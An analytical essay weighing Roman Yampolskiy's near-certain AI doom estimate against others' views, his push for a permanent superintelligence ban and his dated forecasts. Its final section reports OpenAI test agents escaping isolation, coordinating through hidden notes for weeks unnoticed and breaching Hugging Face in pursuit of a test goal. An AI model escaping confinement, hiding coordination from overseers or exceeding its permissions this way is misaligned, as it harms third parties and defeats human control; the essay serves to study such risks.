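Yampolskiy explained "keep adding nines" by saying that he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons "independent of mine", so each of them logically adds another nine. The arithmetic is right if the reasons are independent. Suppose there are three independent routes to doom, each with a 90 percent chance of happening. The chance of escaping all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so the chance of doom is 99.9 percent. A fourth such route would make it 99.99 percent.

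But routes that share an assumption are not independent. Suppose all three routes begin with someone building a superintelligence, and there is a 90 percent chance of that. Their combined probability then cannot exceed 90 percent, and adding more routes of this kind would not raise that limit. Most of the dangers Yampolskiy describes share this starting point, along with his claim that people would be unable to control the machine. Thinking of another danger that depends on both assumptions does not make either one more likely to be true.

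His rule also counts only the people who agree with him. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, lowered his estimate to account for other people's views. In a 2024 question-and-answer session with the research group METR, he put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, though he said his own impression was that it was above 50 percent.

### Can defenses keep up?

Fridman also objected that AI improves gradually. He argued that working with one model gives developers a sense of what the next will be able to do, so nobody will jump from a system that helps with emails to one that destroys civilization. People could see what kinds of danger were coming, he said, and prepare for them as they do in computer security.

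Yampolskiy replied on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "we can definitely keep up for a while," but not indefinitely. He argued that the gap in intelligence would eventually be too wide, and that an attacker needs to find only one weakness while defenders have to protect everything. He also doubted that people would notice each step in time, because developers learn what a model can do only after training it. In his example, a model that started a nine-month training run at about human level and became superintelligent after two months would already be dangerous when testing began.

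Even then, testers would find only the abilities they thought to look for. Someone might be able to multiply 20-digit numbers in his head, and you wouldn't know unless you asked. Fridman answered that a model's hidden abilities would probably be about as great as its known ones. Yampolskiy had no evidence that they would be far greater, but he pointed out that a model with a general ability to learn could become more dangerous after its release.

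He now cites a real case. By his account on The Great Simplification, thousands of AI agents worked together for four months in 2026 to get around their restrictions, and people took months to notice. This supports his argument about detection. But people did find out and were still in charge, so the case also fits Fridman's expectation that smaller failures will come before larger ones and give people warning. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone will heed such warnings. He compares AI accidents to vaccines, because people see that everyone is still here and learn to tolerate the next accident.

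Fridman also argued that if superintelligence is decades away, there is more time to develop tools for safety. Yampolskiy said he could accept a disagreement over whether it is years or decades away. A delay hardly weakens his claim about what happens eventually. It matters more for a claim about the next hundred years, because it leaves fewer dangerous years in that period and gives researchers longer to find an answer. Yampolskiy expects little from the extra time. He said that ten times the computing power makes a better model, but a safety organization given ten times the money does not produce ten times the safety.

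### What other people think

PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, puts Yampolskiy at the top of its *List of p(doom) values*, but warns that people define doom differently and often give no time period. AI Impacts collects older forecasts and records the conditions attached to each. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that AI had a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120. But he gave a 20 percent chance that, if someone creates something smarter than us this century, humanity will fail to survive in control of its own future. If he meant roughly the same outcome both times, the two figures imply about an even chance that someone creates it.

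| Who | Estimate | Chance of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2022 | About 100% | AGI killing everyone | AI Impacts |
| Nate Soares, 2021 | 77% | Existential catastrophe from advanced AI by 2070 | AI Impacts |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Axios |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Doom, no period given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Doom, no period given | Axios |
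| Survey of 2,700 AI researchers | 5% | Human extinction | Altchek |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | Below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity | TechRadar |

The survey's 5 percent is a median, and the average answer was 14.4 percent. Two estimates from the autumn of 2026 are also well below Yampolskiy's. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave 50 percent if someone creates a superintelligence.

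None of these people has measured the risk either. Hinton told CNN, as Axios reports, that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention their "concerns" about assigning a p(doom), even though they are nearly as pessimistic as Yampolskiy. So the fact that most estimates are lower doesn't prove Yampolskiy wrong, but when well-informed people disagree this widely, he needs very strong evidence to rule out nearly all of their estimates.

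Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent is not justified by the standard he applies to others. He told Lex Fridman that mathematicians have found errors in theorems accepted for hundreds of years, and that a long enough proof about a complex world probably contains a mistake. His own case for doom is a long argument about a complex world, and much of it is not a proof. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that it contains a serious error, and that humanity would then have an even chance of surviving. That alone gives humanity a 2.5 percent chance of survival, 25 times the 0.1 percent his estimate allows. Yampolskiy readily admits that he could be wrong and says his dream is for someone to prove it, but his estimate leaves almost no room for that possibility.

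A high probability of disaster if someone builds a superintelligence soon is much easier to defend than 99.9 percent, since nobody knows how to control one. Yampolskiy's case for stopping does not need a number that high. When Fridman doubted that today's systems would easily turn into independent agents, Yampolskiy said Fridman might be completely right, but asked what probability he would put on it. Even a 10 percent chance of being wrong, Yampolskiy said, would mean "betting all of humanity".

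## What does he want done, and how have his forecasts held up?

Yampolskiy wants governments to ban general superintelligence permanently and to leave narrow AI alone. He raised the possibility of a ban in his 2011 conference paper, when he still thought a safe superintelligence was worth building.

### From review boards to a permanent ban

In the longer 2012 version, Yampolskiy and Fox called research into AGI "without careful safety design in advance" unethical, comparing it with medical experiments that can harm participants. They also worried that an AGI modeled on the human mind might be able to suffer, which would make some experiments on it wrong too. They proposed review boards like those that have overseen university research on people since the 1970s. A board of AI experts would decide whether each project was narrow, like a spellchecker, or might lead to an AGI. Restrictions on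 the second kind could range from supervision and funding limits to a "partial or complete ban".

Yampolskiy and Fox had a precedent for scientists restraining themselves. At the Asilomar conference in the 1970s, biologists agreed on safety rules for moving DNA between species and prohibited some experiments, such as cloning pathogens. The two say researchers have largely kept to these rules, even though breaking them could bring a competitive advantage. But the biologists gave up only a few experiments, while a ban on AGI would take away the main thing the leading AI companies are trying to build. Yampolskiy and Fox also meant the boards to make AGI safe, not to prevent it forever, and in the paper they look forward to the benefits of a "superintelligent instrument of the human will".

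In March 2023, Yampolskiy signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In June 2024, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a pause should instead last until developers can explain everything about how a system works, predict its intermediate steps as well as its final goal, control it, verify it and communicate with it unambiguously. If that turned out to be impossible, he said, "then it becomes a permanent ban". He had already argued in 2019 that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's actions, so by his own reasoning nobody could ever meet these conditions.

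Under his 2024 proposal, a working method of control would end the pause. He has since dropped such conditions. "A pause is not enough," he told The Great Simplification in September 2026. "It has to be a permanent ban." If he is wrong about control and someone finds a method that works, a permanent ban would still stay in force until governments repealed it.

His position goes further than the best-known public statements. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* says only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the prohibition could end if scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

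### What he would still allow

Yampolskiy wants to stop companies from training systems on all the data they can find to make them as capable as possible. He wants them to pick one problem instead, such as predicting how proteins fold, and train a system to do only that. A person would then decide how to use it. He told the podcast Triggernometry (2026) that AI could cure cancer this way, "one specific disease at a time", and pointed out that the people who used narrow AI to predict protein folding won a Nobel Prize.

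People would still give up some benefits by relying on narrow systems. In 2024 Yampolskiy said that these systems could provide "most of the benefits", but in 2026 he said they could provide all the economic benefits and all the knowledge. The second claim is hard to reconcile with his estimate on Triggernometry that free machine labor would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Replacing that much labor would take systems that can do many kinds of work, and a program built to predict how proteins fold can't also do accounting.

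He has a better answer to people who think the benefits are worth some risk. Fridman compared AI to cars, which most people want to keep even though they kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. Yampolskiy replied that people can make that choice about cars because they have the data. If AI is unpredictable, nobody knows how many people would die for the extra wealth. Developers would be experimenting on eight billion people, who could not give informed consent because they could not know what they were agreeing to. This is a strong reason to refuse the gamble, even if that means giving up large benefits.

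A ban also needs a line between narrow and general systems. The spellchecker was a safe example of narrow AI in 2012, but general language models now check spelling too. In 2024 Fridman thought that the systems companies were building fell "fully within the definition of narrow AI". Yampolskiy thought they were "well beyond" it, since it would take a long time to list everything GPT-4 could do. If the two could not agree about such a well-known model, regulators would struggle with less familiar ones. Yampolskiy's idea of restricting the training data helps, because an inspector can check what a system is trained on more easily than predict what it will be able to do. Someone would still have to decide how much data is too much, and a system trained on all of biology and medicine would be a hard case.

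### Would anyone keep to it?

Yampolskiy relies on self-interest to bring about an agreement. He argues that a machine more capable than all humans combined would leave neither President Trump nor the Chinese Communist Party in charge, so leaders who want to keep power should not build one. The people who run the labs are young and rich, he says, and would lose everything if such a machine were built. Each lab thinks the others would replace it if it stopped alone, so he wants Washington and Beijing to pressure them all to stop at once.

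He told Triggernometry that he suspects China would hold back if the United States signaled that it was not entering an arms race. He cites China's expressed concern about safety and talks between Chinese and American scientists, which he assumes the Chinese government has approved, though such talks are far from a treaty.

Konstantin Kisin, one of the show's hosts, objected that a country could sign an agreement and then cheat, as countries have done with nuclear weapons. Yampolskiy replied that a cheater would gain nothing, because creating an uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, whereas a nuclear weapon does nothing until someone decides to use it.

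That works if leaders believe him. Suppose a leader thinks ruling the world would be a tenth as good for him as extinction would be bad. If his rival keeps the agreement, cheating makes sense only if he is more than about 91 percent sure he can control the machine. But if he expects his rival to build one anyway, holding back does not protect him, and even a small chance of control is a reason to race. Yampolskiy calls this "the dumbest argument ever" and compares it to killing all your friends because someone else might. The comparison assumes that building the machine means certain death, which a government in a race would doubt. Yampolskiy also accepts that AI below the human level can give a country a real military advantage, so both sides have a reason to get as close to that level as they can.

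Each country would therefore need to check what the other was doing. Yampolskiy admitted to Fridman in 2024 that nobody had a meaningful way to monitor training in progress. He compared the cost of building AGI at the time to that of the Manhattan Project. A project that expensive is hard to hide, but he said that if a desktop computer could do the job in five years, "regulation will not help". He called much of the regulation "security theater" but supported it anyway, because red tape slows companies down and moves money from computing power to lawyers.

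By 2026 Yampolskiy was making a ban sound simpler, saying "Not doing things is very easy." That may be true for one lab, but it is much harder for the whole world to refrain forever from something that keeps getting cheaper. He rejects technical safeguards because they would have to work perfectly and forever, but so would a permanent ban. A ban that eventually failed could still give people valuable time, but engineers can say the same about safer AI, which he tells them is not enough.

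### Forecasts with dates

The sooner someone could build a superintelligence, the more urgent a ban is. Yampolskiy often takes his dates from the heads of AI labs or from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but his most widely reported forecast, about jobs, is his own. Shibu (2025), in *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed*, reported Yampolskiy's prediction that AI and humanoid robots would take over most work within five years.

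| Date | Forecast | Whose | Source | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AGI and superintelligence "may be created within decades" | His and Fox's, citing Nick Bostrom | Yampolskiy and Fox | Too vague to score |
| March 2021 | "it may be much sooner than 50 years" | His own | Clearer Thinking | Too vague to score |
| March 2021 | Bigger models will "keep making good progress for a while" | His own | Clearer Thinking | Borne out |
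| June 2024 | "maybe we're two years away" from AGI | Prediction markets and lab heads | Lex Fridman Podcast | Missed, on his definition |
| June 2024 | AGI will cost "$1 billion next year" | His own | Lex Fridman Podcast | Missed |
| September 2025 | AI could leave 99 percent of workers unemployed by 2030 | His own | Shibu | Not yet due |
| April 2026 | AGI "could be a year or two" away | His own | Triggernometry | Not yet due |
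| September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement "can start around" 2027 | His own | The Great Simplification | Not yet due |

The 2021 remark about 50 years sets no deadline, but it has held up well. At the time, people often compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His most impressive forecasts came from the same interview, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. He was right that progress showed no sign of slowing as models grew, and that another "AI winter", when funding dries up, was very unlikely because companies were now paying for the research.

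When Yampolskiy forecast AGI in two years in 2024, he was mostly reporting what others thought. He defined AGI in that interview as a system that could perform in any domain a human could, including physical labor. By December 2026, AI agents could often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they could not do everything a person can, especially physical work. He also mentioned a looser definition, under which a system only has to beat the average person across common tasks, but the forecast could not apply to it because he thought AI had already met it in 2024.

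Almost two years later, he was still saying that AGI was a year or two away. Kisin had just quoted a market that gave OpenAI a 52 percent chance of reaching it by 2030, and Yampolskiy called that date "somewhat conservative". A bet on one company is not directly comparable with the 2024 forecasts, but he now expected AGI sooner than the market implied, instead of deferring to it.

Yampolskiy told Fridman that AGI would cost a trillion dollars today, a billion next year and a million in a few years. He probably meant this figuratively. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, since companies spent far more than a billion dollars on AI in 2025 without building an AGI.

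His latest dates are not consistent. When asked on The Great Simplification about the odds that someone would build a general superintelligence, he said the labs would "get there probably next year". Later in the interview, he said only that recursive self-improvement could start around then, and that he did not know how long it would take to "fully blow up". AI already writes code and runs experiments for the labs, so some people could say the process has begun, while others would say so only once it no longer needs human researchers.

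He also argued that AI should take priority over climate change because the danger from AI "will happen in two, three years". This is his boldest timeline, and it conflicts with his suggestion that a superintelligence might wait before acting and give people a hundred years of utopia.

### Jobs AI could do and jobs people lose

Yampolskiy's forecast of 99 percent unemployment is extreme even among people who expect AI to destroy many jobs. Fortune (2025) compared it with a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thought AI might eliminate half of white-collar roles within five years and push unemployment as high as 20 percent.

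Yampolskiy moves between forecasting that AI will be able to do nearly all work and forecasting that nearly everyone will lose their job, which is a different claim. He told Triggernometry that AI "can" automate every job done on a computer as soon as AGI exists, and that physical work would take another three years because it needs robots. Soon afterwards he said that almost everything "will be 100% gone". That would happen only if employers also bought the systems, governments allowed them, and factories produced enormous numbers of robots. He makes an exception for jobs in which customers prefer a human.

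On Yampolskiy's timeline, AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028 and robots take three more years, so machines would be able to do most physical work in 2030 or 2031. Employers would have to replace almost everyone immediately for his forecast of 99 percent unemployment by 2030 to come true.

So far, AI's abilities have grown much faster than job losses. Kisin said that business owners he knew had stopped hiring but were not laying people off. American office employment has shrunk somewhat while the rest of the economy has added jobs. AI may be part of the reason, but most people who want work still have it. The forecast has four years left, and even then the official unemployment rate might not show whether it came true, because the rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

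### The Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI (2026), AI models it was testing left their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into another company, Hugging Face, in pursuit of a narrow test goal. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that he had published a paper in 2012 about how AI "will escape from any confinement environments", and that the incident showed his predictions were "spot on".

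In 2012 he and Fox wrote more cautiously that confinement might fail against a superintelligence. The incident fits their definition of an escape, but OpenAI's models were not superintelligent, so this was not the case that worried them most.

Yampolskiy also exaggerated some details. He said the agents had worked together for four months, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, dates the origins of the breach to May 7 and the breach itself to July 9, nine weeks later. OpenAI discovered the agents' coordination only in early July, so he was right that it went unnoticed for a long time. He said the agents did "what they decided to do", but OpenAI says all the evidence suggests they were fixated on solving the test they had been given. That is closer to his imagined machine that takes "make all people happy" too literally than to a rebellion. OpenAI had also switched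 off some safeguards for the test, and models are especially capable of such operations without them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The incident is strong evidence that the labs' current isolation methods are not good enough. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence cannot be controlled, because people who think control is difficult but possible also expect early defenses to fail. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved, so the incident cannot test Yampolskiy's claim, which is about a machine that people could not stop.

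People who agree that the incident was serious disagree about what to do next. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety needs open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender". Yampolskiy thinks open source has worked well for ordinary software, but he compares releasing powerful AI agents to giving weapons to psychopaths.
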